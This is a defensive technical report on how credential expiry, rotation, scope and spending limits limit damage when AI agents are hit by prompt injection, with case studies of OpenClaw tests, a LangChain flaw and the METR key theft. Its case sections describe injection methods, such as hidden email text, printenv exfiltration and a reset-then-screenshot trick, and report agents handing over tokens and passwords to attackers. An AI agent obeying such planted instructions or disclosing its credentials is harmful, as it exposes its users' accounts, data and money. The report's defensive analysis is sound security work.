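# Credential lifetime and rotation for AI agents exposed to prompt injection

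## Credentials, token lifetimes and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) divides the typical agent into a planning model, a memory and a set of tools. Some tools, such as web search, fetch information. Others change something, for example by sending an email, running a command or editing a database. Many tools connect to services that accept only known callers, so the agent needs credentials, which are secrets or signed tokens that software uses to prove its identity or permissions.

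Agents also read text that strangers wrote. A language model can mistake an instruction in that text for one from its user, so an attacker who plants one may get the agent to disclose its credentials or use them on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers have long limited the damage from stolen credentials by making them expire quickly and replacing them on a schedule. This helps when an attacker steals an agent's credential, because the credential stops working once it expires, but it helps much less when the attacker misuses a valid credential through the agent itself.

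### How an agent makes an authenticated call

Suppose an agent reads a company's support inbox and files a ticket for each complaint. Its model cannot open a network connection, so it outputs structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as "create ticket" with a title and a description. The program around the model parses that text, builds a web request to the ticket tracker, attaches a credential and sends the request. The tracker checks the credential, creates the ticket and returns a result, which the program adds to the model's input for the next step.

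The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools and data, has draft rules for this exchange. Authorization is optional under the protocol, but where a web-based server uses it, the client must send its token in the "Authorization" header of every request and never in the URL. The server must check that the token was meant for that server and respond to an invalid or expired token with a 401 error. Tool servers that run on the agent's machine and communicate with it through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from the environment, usually from a variable set before the program started.

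The model doesn't need to see the credential at any point in this sequence, but in practice it often can. A user pastes a key into the chat, or a developer writes one into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trace such a key into the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, code that the model generates, and error messages. Engineers built most of these stores to retain and retrieve data, which makes them unsuitable for secrets.

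Storing the key in an environment variable or configuration file keeps it out of the prompt, but an agent that can run commands can still bring it into the model's context by printing the variable or opening the file. A credential broker protects the key more thoroughly. It is a separate trusted component that adds the key to approved requests after they leave the agent.

### Keys, tokens and scopes

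Suppose the company got an API key from the ticket tracker when the agent was new. The key is static, meaning it works until someone revokes or rotates it. Revocation means disabling a credential before it expires, and rotation means putting a new credential in place and disabling the old one. If the company installs a new key but leaves the old one active, a thief who has the old key can still use it.

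The mail side of the agent uses OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act on a person's account at another service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems OAuth addresses. When people gave their passwords to outside applications, those applications had to store them, got far more access than they needed, and kept it with no time limit. The owner could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too.

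OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. The scope is the set of operations and resources the token permits, such as reading the support inbox but not sending mail from it. In the running example, an employee approves the agent's access once. An authorization server then issues an access token, which might last an hour, and may also issue a longer-lived refresh token. The agent presents the access token with each request for mail. Once the token expires, the mail server rejects it. The agent's software then sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one.

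The refresh token never goes to the mail server, so fewer systems handle it. But an attacker who steals it may be able to keep getting new access tokens, unless the authorization server also requires proof of the requester's identity. A one-hour lifetime on the access token is therefore weak evidence of safety if a refresh token valid for months is stored in the same file. The relevant figure is the lifetime of the longest-lived secret an attacker could reach.

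### Why injected instructions get through

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, direct injection means that the attacker controls part of the agent's user input, for example by persuading an employee to paste a "helpful" prompt into the ticket agent. Indirect injection needs no access to the agent. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, document or email and waits for the agent to read them. If the agent reads mail from the public, the attacker only has to send one message to the support address. The survey also describes EchoLeak, an indirect injection attack in which a malicious document in a company email led an assistant to send private data to the attacker's server without any action by the user.

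Older software had a comparable weakness in SQL injection, where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix doesn't work for language models. A model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal boundary between instructions and data. Every attempt to train the model to separate them, or to mark the data with tags, tries to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks a complete fix may never come.

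That argument rests on how the models work, and training might make it moot in practice. The test results are mixed, though on balance they support him. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, with methods that adapted to each defence. Success rose above 90% against most of them, according to the summary in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The earlier near-zero figures had measured resistance to a fixed list of attacks that predated the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) found a similar gap on a smaller scale. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, the purpose-built filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let 28% through once the attacks adapted. Some defences that constrain the whole system, rather than relying on spotting bad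 text, still gave protection.

Models have improved since then. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that by autumn 2026 recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell to fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a public contest in which people write injections. They argue that this figure understates how vulnerable the models are. Their team at Google DeepMind wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent does a task for a user while the result of its last tool call contains the attacker's text. The attacker wins if the agent's next step is one specific, unrelated tool call with the right arguments. In one scenario, the user wants a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to log a set of vital signs. Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario, sharing notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 tries between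 them.

The most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 66 of the 100 scenarios when the attackers ran on that same model, and in 87 if only the first 150 tries are counted. Three leading open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) resisted in one scenario each. Attacker strength mattered a great deal, since Argon resisted in every scenario through the first 150 tries when weaker Gemini models ran the attack.

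These numbers can't be read as a rate of credential theft. The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model and deliberately chose mostly harmless goals, so a model's knowledge that leaking a key is dangerous did little to protect it. An outsider writing to a support inbox also may not get 320 tries with feedback. A separate comparison left Google's outside defences on, but used an older Gemini model as the target and a different attacking model. In that comparison, the method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. That rate is much lower, but still worrying for an inbox that anyone can write to.

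Real attacks have so far been cruder than laboratory ones. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched a large archive of public web pages for planted instructions and found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and people experimenting. Malicious attempts showed little sophistication, but they rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security foundation OWASP kept prompt injection at the top of its list of language-model risks in August 2026 despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. A company could reasonably expect its ticket agent to meet few competent attacks this year, but it could not assume that the model will refuse them all. Other controls, including the agent's credentials, therefore have to limit what a successful injection can do.

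### From a leaked key to a lasting one

Kenney and colleagues, who work at the software company Corvic AI, describe the exposure of a credential as a chain of five stages. The ticket agent can pass through all of them:

1. Introduction: a developer pastes the tracker's static key into the agent's system prompt.
2. Propagation: the key spreads to conversation histories, logs and memory.
3. Trigger: an email arrives with hidden text telling the agent to include its configuration in a reply. A model error with no attacker behind it can also start this stage.
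4. Execution: someone uses the key's authority to read, change or delete tickets.
5. Persistence: the attacker keeps the key and goes on using it from another computer, outside the agent and outside the company's control.

A shorter lifetime acts mainly on the fifth stage, because the attacker's copy stops working sooner. It also makes the second stage somewhat less harmful. Copies still pile up, but an attacker who finds a year-old log full of one-hour tokens can't use them. Lifetime doesn't affect whether a developer pastes the key or whether the model obeys the email. It also doesn't narrow the fourth stage while the credential is valid, because a token that can delete every ticket can do so in its first minute.

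Besides expiry, sender-constrained tokens can defend against the fifth stage, persistence. That stage relies on a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. A sender-constrained token works only with proof of a private key held by its rightful user, so a copy of the token isn't enough to use it elsewhere. Google has applied this idea to browser logins. Since April 2026, Chrome on Windows has been able to tie a login session to a key that cannot leave the machine's security hardware.

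Instead of requesting the key, the email's hidden text could tell the agent to search the inbox for messages about salaries and copy them into a ticket that outside customers can read. The agent would do this with its own valid tokens, from its usual machine, through the proper interface. No credential would leak, and the chain's fifth stage would never happen. If the mail token expired halfway through, the agent's software would fetch a new one, as it should, and the work would continue. Tying the token to the machine would not help either, because the request would come from the right machine.

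Prompt injection is an example of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find and remove the confusion. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* similarly calls injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem".

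The scope of the credential and an independent check on each action are what limit misuse. David C relays a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A member of the public may submit a complaint, so while the ticket agent reads mail from the public, it should be able to create a ticket in one queue and do nothing else. Under that rule the salary request fails however persuasive the email is, because the agent has no permission to search the inbox. Expiry helps only slightly, by leaving an idle agent with no authority to exploit until its next run.

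Misuse and theft can also lead to each other. A hijacked agent may print its own key in a ticket, exposing it to theft. Before a stolen token expires, an attacker may use it to create a longer-lived credential, if the token's scope allows it.

### The mean exposure window

One can calculate how much rotation helps against theft. The exposure window is the time during which a stolen credential still works for the thief. Suppose a company replaces a credential every R days and a thief steals it at a random moment in that cycle. Suppose also that, if there were no scheduled replacement, the company would detect the theft and revoke the credential D days after the theft. The window closes at the replacement or the revocation, whichever comes first.

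Because the theft falls at a random moment, the time left until the next replacement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to R days. Take first the case where D is at most R. With probability 1 − D/R more than D days remain, so detection closes the window and it lasts D days. With probability D/R fewer than D days remain. Replacement then closes it, after D/2 days on average. The mean window is

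D(1 − D/R) + (D/R)(D/2) = D − D²/(2R).

If R is smaller than D, replacement always comes first and the mean is R/2. The two expressions agree when R equals D. Some round numbers show how they behave:

| Replaced every | Mean window if detection takes 10 days | Mean window if detection takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 9.9 days | 86.3 days |
| 90 days | 9.4 days | 45 days |
| 30 days | 8.3 days | 15 days |
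| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 0.5 days |

For a company that detects thefts within ten days, moving from yearly to monthly rotation shortens the time a stolen credential stays usable by only about a day and a half, but moving to daily rotation shortens it a lot. For a company that takes a hundred days, monthly rotation already removes most of that time. Rotation starts to help much when its interval is around the detection time or shorter, and if nobody ever detects the theft, only rotation ends the thief's access.

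The formula depends on two assumptions that often fail in real systems. The first is that the old credential stops working as soon as it is replaced. If it stays active, rotation doesn't shorten the window, which is then D. The second is that the thief can't steal the next credential. An attacker who still controls the agent, or who took a refresh token along with the access token, can collect each replacement, and the window then lasts until somebody removes that access.

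The assumption that theft happens at a random moment is doubtful for agents. If the ticket agent receives a one-hour token at the start of each run and opens the hostile email two minutes later, the thief has 58 minutes, whereas the formula would give an average of 30. For tokens issued at the start of a task, assuming that the thief gets the full lifetime is safer. Treating D as a fixed number is a milder simplification, because when detection times vary, using their average in the formula makes the mean window too long, if anything.

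How long a stolen credential works is only a proxy for the damage it can do. A thief who wants to run up charges on someone else's account benefits from every extra day. But a thief who wants to copy the ticket database may need only a few minutes, which makes a one-hour token about as useful as a one-year key.

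## Long-lived keys in agent settings: MCP server surveys and Okta's OpenClaw tests

Rotation shortens the exposure window only if someone replaces the key, and many keys that agents use have no replacement date. Suppose a developer connects the ticket agent to the tracker through an MCP server on her laptop. She creates an API key on the tracker's website and pastes it into the settings file of her AI application, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor. Each time the application starts, it launches the server and passes it the key from that file.

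*The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a study for the identity company Okta, found that a GitHub server stopped with an error if its settings file contained no token. By default, any user of the computer could also read the settings files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code. OAuth would give the server a short-lived token with a narrow scope, but many services don't support it, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). Users of those services have to supply a long-term key instead.

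### How common static keys are

Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, tried to measure how many servers work this way. His team at the security company Astrix searched GitHub for MCP servers, taking the projects with the most stars first. GitHub returns only the first 1,000 results per query, so they ran many narrow queries, for example by programming language or by the name of Claude Desktop's settings file. They downloaded the README files (the introductory documentation) of 5,205 repositories and had a language model classify them. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server.

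Of the remaining servers, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are similar keys tied to a user's account, and 8.5% used OAuth. The model couldn't classify the credentials of another 26.4%. These three groups make up the 88% of servers that seemed to need a credential. Static keys would account for 60% of that group if every unclassified server used OAuth, and 90% if they all used static keys. Static keys are therefore more common than OAuth in either case, provided that the model sorted the other servers correctly.

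A README contains instructions for setting up a server, so it doesn't show how old a user's key is, what the key permits or when anyone last replaced it. Skverer describes the static keys as rarely rotated, but his method didn't measure rotation. The survey also counts each server once, however many people use it. His figure that 79% of servers taking API keys read them from environment variables is even less certain, because values in a settings file usually end up in environment variables too, and the model didn't reliably distinguish the two.

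Winterford and colleagues found a similar pattern in the third-party plugins that connect Microsoft's Security Copilot to other companies' security products. Three quarters supported API keys, 20% supported a username and password, and only 5% supported OAuth. They thought this was partly because the makers of those security products hadn't invested in newer ways of logging in.

Company staff can also create this kind of access without writing code. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* covers "agentic chatbots", which are custom assistants on platforms such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot with access to company systems or data. Among Token Security's customers, 51% of these chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. Nobody had used 65.4% of the chatbots since their creation, but their access remained active.

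Token Security doesn't give a sample size or dates for these figures, so it is hard to judge how far they apply to other companies. The 51% is a share of actions, so a single key behind ten actions could count ten times. Some of the chatbots counted in the 65.4% may connect through OAuth or hold only uploaded files, so that figure isn't the share with a forgotten static key. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, the company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says that people hard-code keys because it is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, and that the business users who build many of these chatbots often don't know what OAuth is.

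An unused chatbot reads nothing, so nobody can inject instructions into it until someone opens it. Employees may be able to open one easily, since 28.8% of the agentic chatbots were available to the whole organization. A static key behind a forgotten chatbot has close to the worst-case exposure window, because nobody replaces the key and probably nobody checks how it is used.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that the company's scans of public code on GitHub found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Developers also published 43% more commits (saved changes to code), so AI-service leaks per commit rose by about a quarter. Some of that rise may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. Thieves want such keys, and in March 2026 one took a model API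 key from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

The count doesn't show how many of these secrets an agent could read, since an ordinary website that sends questions to a language model also needs an API key. Nor does it show how many of the keys still worked or how many of them thieves used. A narrower, more relevant figure comes from MCP configuration files on public GitHub, where GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked when it found them. Some official setup guides contributed to the problem by showing users how to put a key directly in the file.

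The best evidence on lifetime comes from GitGuardian, which repeatedly tests older leaked credentials of every kind. Of those it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026, so fewer than one in ten of those still working in 2025 stopped working over the next year. The exposure window for these keys is therefore years long, and publication on GitHub did little to shorten it.

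Astrix, Token Security and GitGuardian all sell products for finding or managing credentials, so they benefit when the problem looks large. Skverer's figures are the easiest to check because he describes his method and its failures, and Token Security's are the hardest. None of the three measured how often an attacker obtained a key through prompt injection.

### Why an agent can read an environment variable

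Security advice about environment variables is inconsistent. Under the MCP draft rules, local servers are to take their credentials from the environment, and GitGuardian recommends environment variables filled by a secrets manager over keys written in a settings file. Microsoft's *MCP01*, a guide to securing MCP servers, lists environment variables among the places where badly stored secrets are easy targets. The advice differs because it addresses different threats. Moving a key from a file to a variable stops a developer from publishing it by accident, but it may do nothing to protect the key from an agent that can run commands.

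An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. By default, any program it launches gets a copy. If the developer sets the tracker's key in her terminal and starts a coding agent there, the agent has the key, and so does every command shell the agent opens. The command `printenv` lists all the variables, so an attacker only needs to use hidden text to get the agent to run that command and send the output somewhere.

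Giving the key only to the MCP server is somewhat better, because the agent's shell doesn't inherit it. But the shell normally runs under the same user account as the server, so it can open the settings file that holds the key. On Linux it can usually also read the server's environment variables, through a file that the system provides for each running program. The operating system grants access by user account, so a command injected through a hostile email runs with the developer's permissions. Putting the server in a container doesn't necessarily help. Winterford and colleagues point out that anyone who can use Docker's `inspect` command can see the container's variables in plain text.

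With its survey, Astrix released a tool that removes the key from the settings file. The tool fetches the key from a vault (an encrypted store for secrets) and places it in the server's environment at launch. Skverer acknowledges that this doesn't narrow the key's scope or shorten its life, and suggests adding automatic rotation in the vault. That is sensible, but a running server keeps the environment variables it started with, so it would go on using the old key until someone restarted it. The company would then have to accept failed requests or leave the old key active for a while, which would also keep a stolen copy working.

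Copies also make keys harder to replace. In late 2025, the Shai-Hulud 2 attack spread through JavaScript packages and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the secrets from 6,943 machines and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. A developer who moves one copy into a vault may leave seven others where an agent can find them.

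The first entry in OWASP's top ten risks for MCP, a list still in beta, is MCP01, which covers hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets that end up in a model's memory or in protocol logs. It lists prompt injection as one way an attacker may retrieve them. In an example from Microsoft's guide to the entry, a user asks an agent to list all API tokens from earlier sessions. The guide recommends a short lifetime for stored session data so that leaked secrets don't remain there. A thief may still read a key before the software deletes it, so a company would also want the key to expire, which limits how long a stolen copy works.

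Credential brokers, which a later section tests, avoid much of this by keeping the key where the agent's commands can't reach it.

### How saved program state exposed keys in LangChain

An agent can also expose an environment variable without running a command. LangChain, a framework for building agents, had a flaw that allowed this until December 2025. Programs built with LangChain often save objects, such as a model's response, as structured text and rebuild them later. LangChain marks its own saved objects with the label "lc", and one type of marked object is a placeholder for a secret. When LangChain rebuilds the placeholder, it fills in the value of a named environment variable, so a developer can save a program's settings without writing the secret into them.

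The functions that saved objects failed to check whether ordinary data contained the same label. The maintainers' advisory, which the public vulnerability database OSV reproduces as *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), explains how an attacker could use this. The attacker uses prompt injection to make the model include a fake placeholder in the extra fields of its response, naming a variable such as the one that holds the OpenAI key. LangChain saves the response while streaming it. When it rebuilds the response, it treats the placeholder as one of its own and replaces it with the real key. The attacker still needs the rebuilt data to reach a place they can read, such as a reply or a shared log.

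The advisory rates the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-68664, at 9.3 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives its publication date as 23 December 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* lists versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of LangChain's core package as fixed. The maintainers also changed a default so that the loading functions no longer fill in secrets from the environment unless a developer enables this.

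A rule against running `printenv` would not have stopped this attack, because the library read the variable from within the same program. Updating LangChain doesn't disable a key that leaked before the update, so a company that had exposed one would still need to replace it.

### Okta's tests of OpenClaw

In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested what an agent would do with secrets it could already reach. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent launched in November 2025 that can read files, browse the web and, if the user allows it, run commands on the user's computer. OpenClaw supports OAuth for some services. For others, it can keep the secret in an unencrypted settings file that the agent can access.

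The most detailed test assumed a lot in the attacker's favour. The user had given OpenClaw full access to a computer, including Keychain, Apple's password store, and regularly controlled the agent through Telegram. The attacker had already taken over the user's Telegram account, so the model behind the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the attacker's requests through the user's usual channel. An attacker who can only email a support inbox is in a much weaker position.

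The attacker asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but not to show it in Telegram, saying that would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and displayed the refresh token in a terminal window. The attacker then reset the agent, erasing its record of what it had done, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted one in the Telegram chat with the token visible.

Neither request looked especially dangerous on its own. The model could have connected them only if the first was still in its memory, and the attacker was able to delete it. The attacker had stolen a refresh token and still controlled the agent, so neither short-lived access tokens nor rotation would have shut the attacker out. The owner would have had to recover the Telegram account or disconnect the agent from it, and then revoke the token.

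In other tests the agent disclosed credentials with less prompting. One agent, when asked for the refresh token of a test Gmail account, sent it over Telegram and then immediately warned the user to revoke it. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent a Wi-Fi password to an attacker over Telegram because the user had earlier clicked "always allow" for some Keychain items. Claude models also refused some requests, especially after repeated attempts. Kirk and Daly don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so their examples show that these leaks can happen but give little evidence of how often. Okta also sells products for managing agents' access.

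Researchers at Varonis, another security company, got a similar result without assuming a stolen account. VPN Central's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation* describes how they sent phishing emails to an OpenClaw agent that managed an inbox of invented business data. In one scenario, the agent forwarded mock Amazon cloud keys, database connection details and server login details to an outside Gmail address. This setup is much closer to the ticket agent's, since anyone can email that agent.

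One of Okta's leaks involved no attacker. Kirk and Daly built a website for an imaginary pie business and told an agent to fill in its inquiry form. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety restrictions, and its system prompt mentioned a tool for managing credentials. The agent entered every credential it had into the email field, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub personal access token. Short credential lifetimes would have helped more here than in the Telegram test, because the website's owner would have received the credentials only once and had no way to ask for new ones.

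## The theft of METR's model API key, March 2026

In Okta's Telegram test, the attacker already controlled the channel through which the user instructed the agent. An intruder at the evaluation organization METR reached much the same position by finding a web app whose login check had stopped working. METR (2026) reports how long the theft lasted and what the stolen usage was worth, so we can estimate how much a shorter key lifetime would have saved.

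### How the intruder got the key

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, and had deliberately put the server on the public internet behind a Google login. The app was "vibe-coded" (an AI model had written most of it from the researcher's instructions), and its login check failed open, letting everyone in when it broke. The app gave no warning, so for several days anyone who found the address could use the agents.

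METR suspects that the intruder found the address in certificate transparency lists. These are public records of the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections, so a new site tends to appear there soon after it goes live. Someone looking for model keys can search them for names that suggest language models or agents.

The server held an API key for METR's account with a model developer. The intruder asked an agent for the key and got it, then added their own SSH key to the server's list of permitted keys. This let them log in remotely without using the app, even if the researcher later repaired it. Over three weeks, the intruder used the stolen API key to consume credits worth about $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that the developer had given METR the credits for free, so the figure is the commercial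 value of the usage, not a cash loss.

The intruder used direct prompting rather than indirect injection, so a filter that looks for hostile text in web pages or emails would have found nothing. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often planted text leaks keys, but it is better evidence of what happens after a leak, because a copied key works the same way however the thief got it.

The stolen key worked only on public models, which limited the harm. METR keeps keys for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, behind stricter barriers, and this researcher had no access to them. METR and its security consultant, Calif, investigated and concluded that the intruder had compromised nothing else.

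### Why detection took three weeks

The $600,000 of unexplained usage was harder to notice at METR than it would have been at most organizations, because METR routinely runs large evaluations. Staff were also used to seeing frequent strange errors when working with models before their release. Many of those errors were spurious, including messages about exceeding the developer's rate limits, so more of them didn't look like a sign of theft. Some users of METR's internal dashboard also couldn't see the data on rate-limited requests.

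Because the credits were free, METR did not receive a rising bill that might have alerted its finance staff. It also had no way at the time to set a spending limit on this type of key.

Once staff realized the extra usage didn't come from any evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server. They revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its disk for investigation, replaced the credentials they found, and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR then added spending alerts to keys where it could, tightened its rules about putting METR credentials on outside machines, and introduced a security review for apps that researchers make public.

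METR also shortened its credential lifetimes and narrowed some permissions, as part of a wider overhaul after this theft and a campaign against its public systems in May. METR doesn't give the new lifetimes.

### What scheduled replacement might have saved

The first section's formula for the mean exposure window gives a rough idea of what METR could have gained from replacing the key on a schedule. The figures below are an illustration, not a reconstruction of the theft. They assume that D, the time until detection and revocation, was 21 days, that the thief spent a steady $28,600 or so a day, and that the formula's other assumptions hold, including that the thief couldn't get the next key.

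| Key replaced every | Mean window | Mean cost | Chance that detection comes before replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 18.6 days | $530,000 | 77% |
| 30 days | 13.7 days | $390,000 | 30% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | $100,000 | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | $150 | 0% |

Quarterly replacement looks even weaker in the table's last column than in the averages. In about three out of four thefts, it would have saved nothing because METR would have found the thief before the replacement date. A thief who took a 15-minute token as soon as it was issued could spend about $300, twice the average in the table.

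Some developers now let customers enforce such a schedule. Since 10 September 2026, OpenAI has let administrators set a maximum lifetime for all new project keys, according to *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the Latvian edition of its release notes. Such a limit would stop a researcher from creating a permanent key for a temporary experiment, although a 90-day maximum would have done little in METR's case.

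The example's weakest assumption is that the thief spent at an even rate. METR doesn't publish the thief's daily usage, and other thieves have spent much faster. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes findings from Google's threat intelligence group and its incident responders at Mandiant. One thief, who supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a service that resells access to AI models, made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

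That is about $125,000 an hour. At that rate, the average 7.5 minutes left on a stolen 15-minute token would cost about $15,600, roughly a hundred times the figure in the table. Less frequent replacement would reduce the cost much less. If detection takes eight hours, the formula shows that monthly replacement reduces the mean cost by about half of one percent, and daily replacement by a sixth. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports an even faster burst in CrowdStrike's data, with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A thief working at that speed could finish well before a 15-minute token expired.

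Some thieves start slowly instead. Google's researchers found a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. If METR's intruder did the same and spent most of the credits in the third week, weekly replacement would have saved more than the table suggests.

Short lifetimes may also make a key less attractive to steal, because someone reselling access needs keys that last or a way to keep collecting new ones. Jet Night charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited access, and its customers lost service several times, probably because victims had revoked keys.

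### How the SSH key could have defeated expiry

If METR's server had used 15-minute tokens instead of a static key, some program on the server would have had to fetch a new token every 15 minutes for as long as the researcher's agents ran. The intruder, who could log in through SSH, might have copied each token as it arrived or requested tokens the same way that program did. A short script could have done this continuously. The exposure window would then have returned to 21 days, and the illustrative cost to $600,000.

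At first, while the app's login was broken, the intruder did not need the SSH key. They could have asked the agent for its latest token every 15 minutes.

Some methods of issuing short-lived tokens could have blocked this route, depending on how METR set them up. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), since May 2026 a program has been able to exchange an identity token from another trusted system, such as a cloud provider, for a short-lived OpenAI token, so the server doesn't need to store a permanent key. If METR had accepted only identities from its own infrastructure, the researcher's personal server could not have obtained a token. An intruder on the personal server could probably have made the same exchange if METR had accepted that server's identity. METR doesn't name the model developer, so it is unclear whether any such option existed for its key.

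Restricting a key to certain network addresses has a similar weakness. It would have stopped the intruder from using the copied key on other computers, but not from sending requests through the researcher's server. The restriction would still have helped, because stopping that server would then have ended the theft at once.

Short-lived tokens help most after the defender cuts off the intruder's source of new ones. If METR had stopped the server without revoking the static key, the intruder's copy would have kept working. A copied 15-minute token would have expired within that time, even if nobody knew the intruder had it.

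A breach at the hosting company Railway in October 2026 is closer to the kind of theft that expiry can limit. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* gives the company's account. The intrusion began on 20 October, and Railway removed the intruder the next day. By then the intruder had searched for names that matched AI providers' keys and decrypted stored environment variables from as many as 100,000 customer workspaces. Stolen short-lived tokens would soon have expired, and the intruder could no longer return to Railway for replacements. Static keys worked until each customer, or the provider, disabled them.

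Even a deliberate replacement of credentials can fail if the intruder keeps some access. In late February 2026, attackers took a privileged token from the automated build system of Trivy, an open-source security scanner. The maintainers replaced credentials on 1 March, but the process took a few days and they didn't disable all the old ones at the same time. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets as they appeared. That explanation hasn't been established, but Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that the attackers still had valid credentials. On 19 March they used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The maintainers contained that attack within hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March.

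METR avoided this problem by cutting off the researcher's access and stopping the server before replacing the credentials, so the intruder could no longer use the SSH key to reach the server and collect the new ones. Google's researchers found intruders who prepared for such a response by creating extra accounts, including one disguised as a tool for reducing bills. Defenders have to find those accounts too, because they work without the original key.

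### What a spending limit would have done

A spending limit works the same way regardless of how a thief gets the credential or how often they renew it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which sends a notification and lets requests continue, from a hard limit, which makes requests fail once monthly spending reaches a set amount. Customers can apply a hard limit to an organization or to one project. OpenAI introduced hard limits on 22 July 2026, four months after the theft at METR.

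If METR had been able to put the researcher's agents in a separate project with a hard limit of $5,000 a month, a thief spending at an even rate of $28,600 a day would have reached the limit in a little over four hours. The SSH key wouldn't have let the thief spend more, because every new token for the project would have counted toward the same limit. The limit resets each month, so a three-week theft that ran past the end of a month could have cost $10,000, still less than 2% of $600,000.

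A spending limit on METR's whole account would have helped far less. It would have had to be high enough for the largest legitimate evaluation, and a thief could have spent whatever was left. Limits work better for small projects with predictable costs. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia describes three developers in Mexico who normally paid about $180 a month until someone ran up the larger bill on their key over two days in February. If the charges accrued evenly over those two days, replacing the key every month would have saved them only about $2,700 on average. A $500 limit would have prevented almost the entire bill.

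Hard limits do not stop spending immediately. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay at about ten minutes for its project limits, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. At their average rates of spending, ten minutes would have added less than $300 for the Mexican developers and about $21,000 for the victim that lost nearly $1 million in eight hours.

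Alerts shorten detection time. If an alert had led METR to revoke the key after one day, the illustrative loss would have been $28,600 even with a static key. But someone has to read the alert and believe it, and METR's staff had learned to ignore odd messages about usage. After the theft, METR worked on removing uninformative alerts.

A hard limit works even if no one notices the theft, but once a thief uses up the monthly allowance, the project's legitimate work also stops until an administrator raises the limit or the month ends. A researcher can probably accept that interruption to an experiment, but a company whose ticket agent answers customers may prefer a higher hard limit, with alerts well below it.

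The thief must also be unable to change the spending limit. At OpenAI, changing it requires permission to manage the organization's or project's settings, which a key that only runs models doesn't need. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that thieves with privileged developer accounts can remove billing limits, switch off usage alerts and create new keys. It recommends combining spending limits with short-term tokens and network restrictions. Palo Alto Networks sells products for managing AI keys and budgets, but following this advice doesn't require them.

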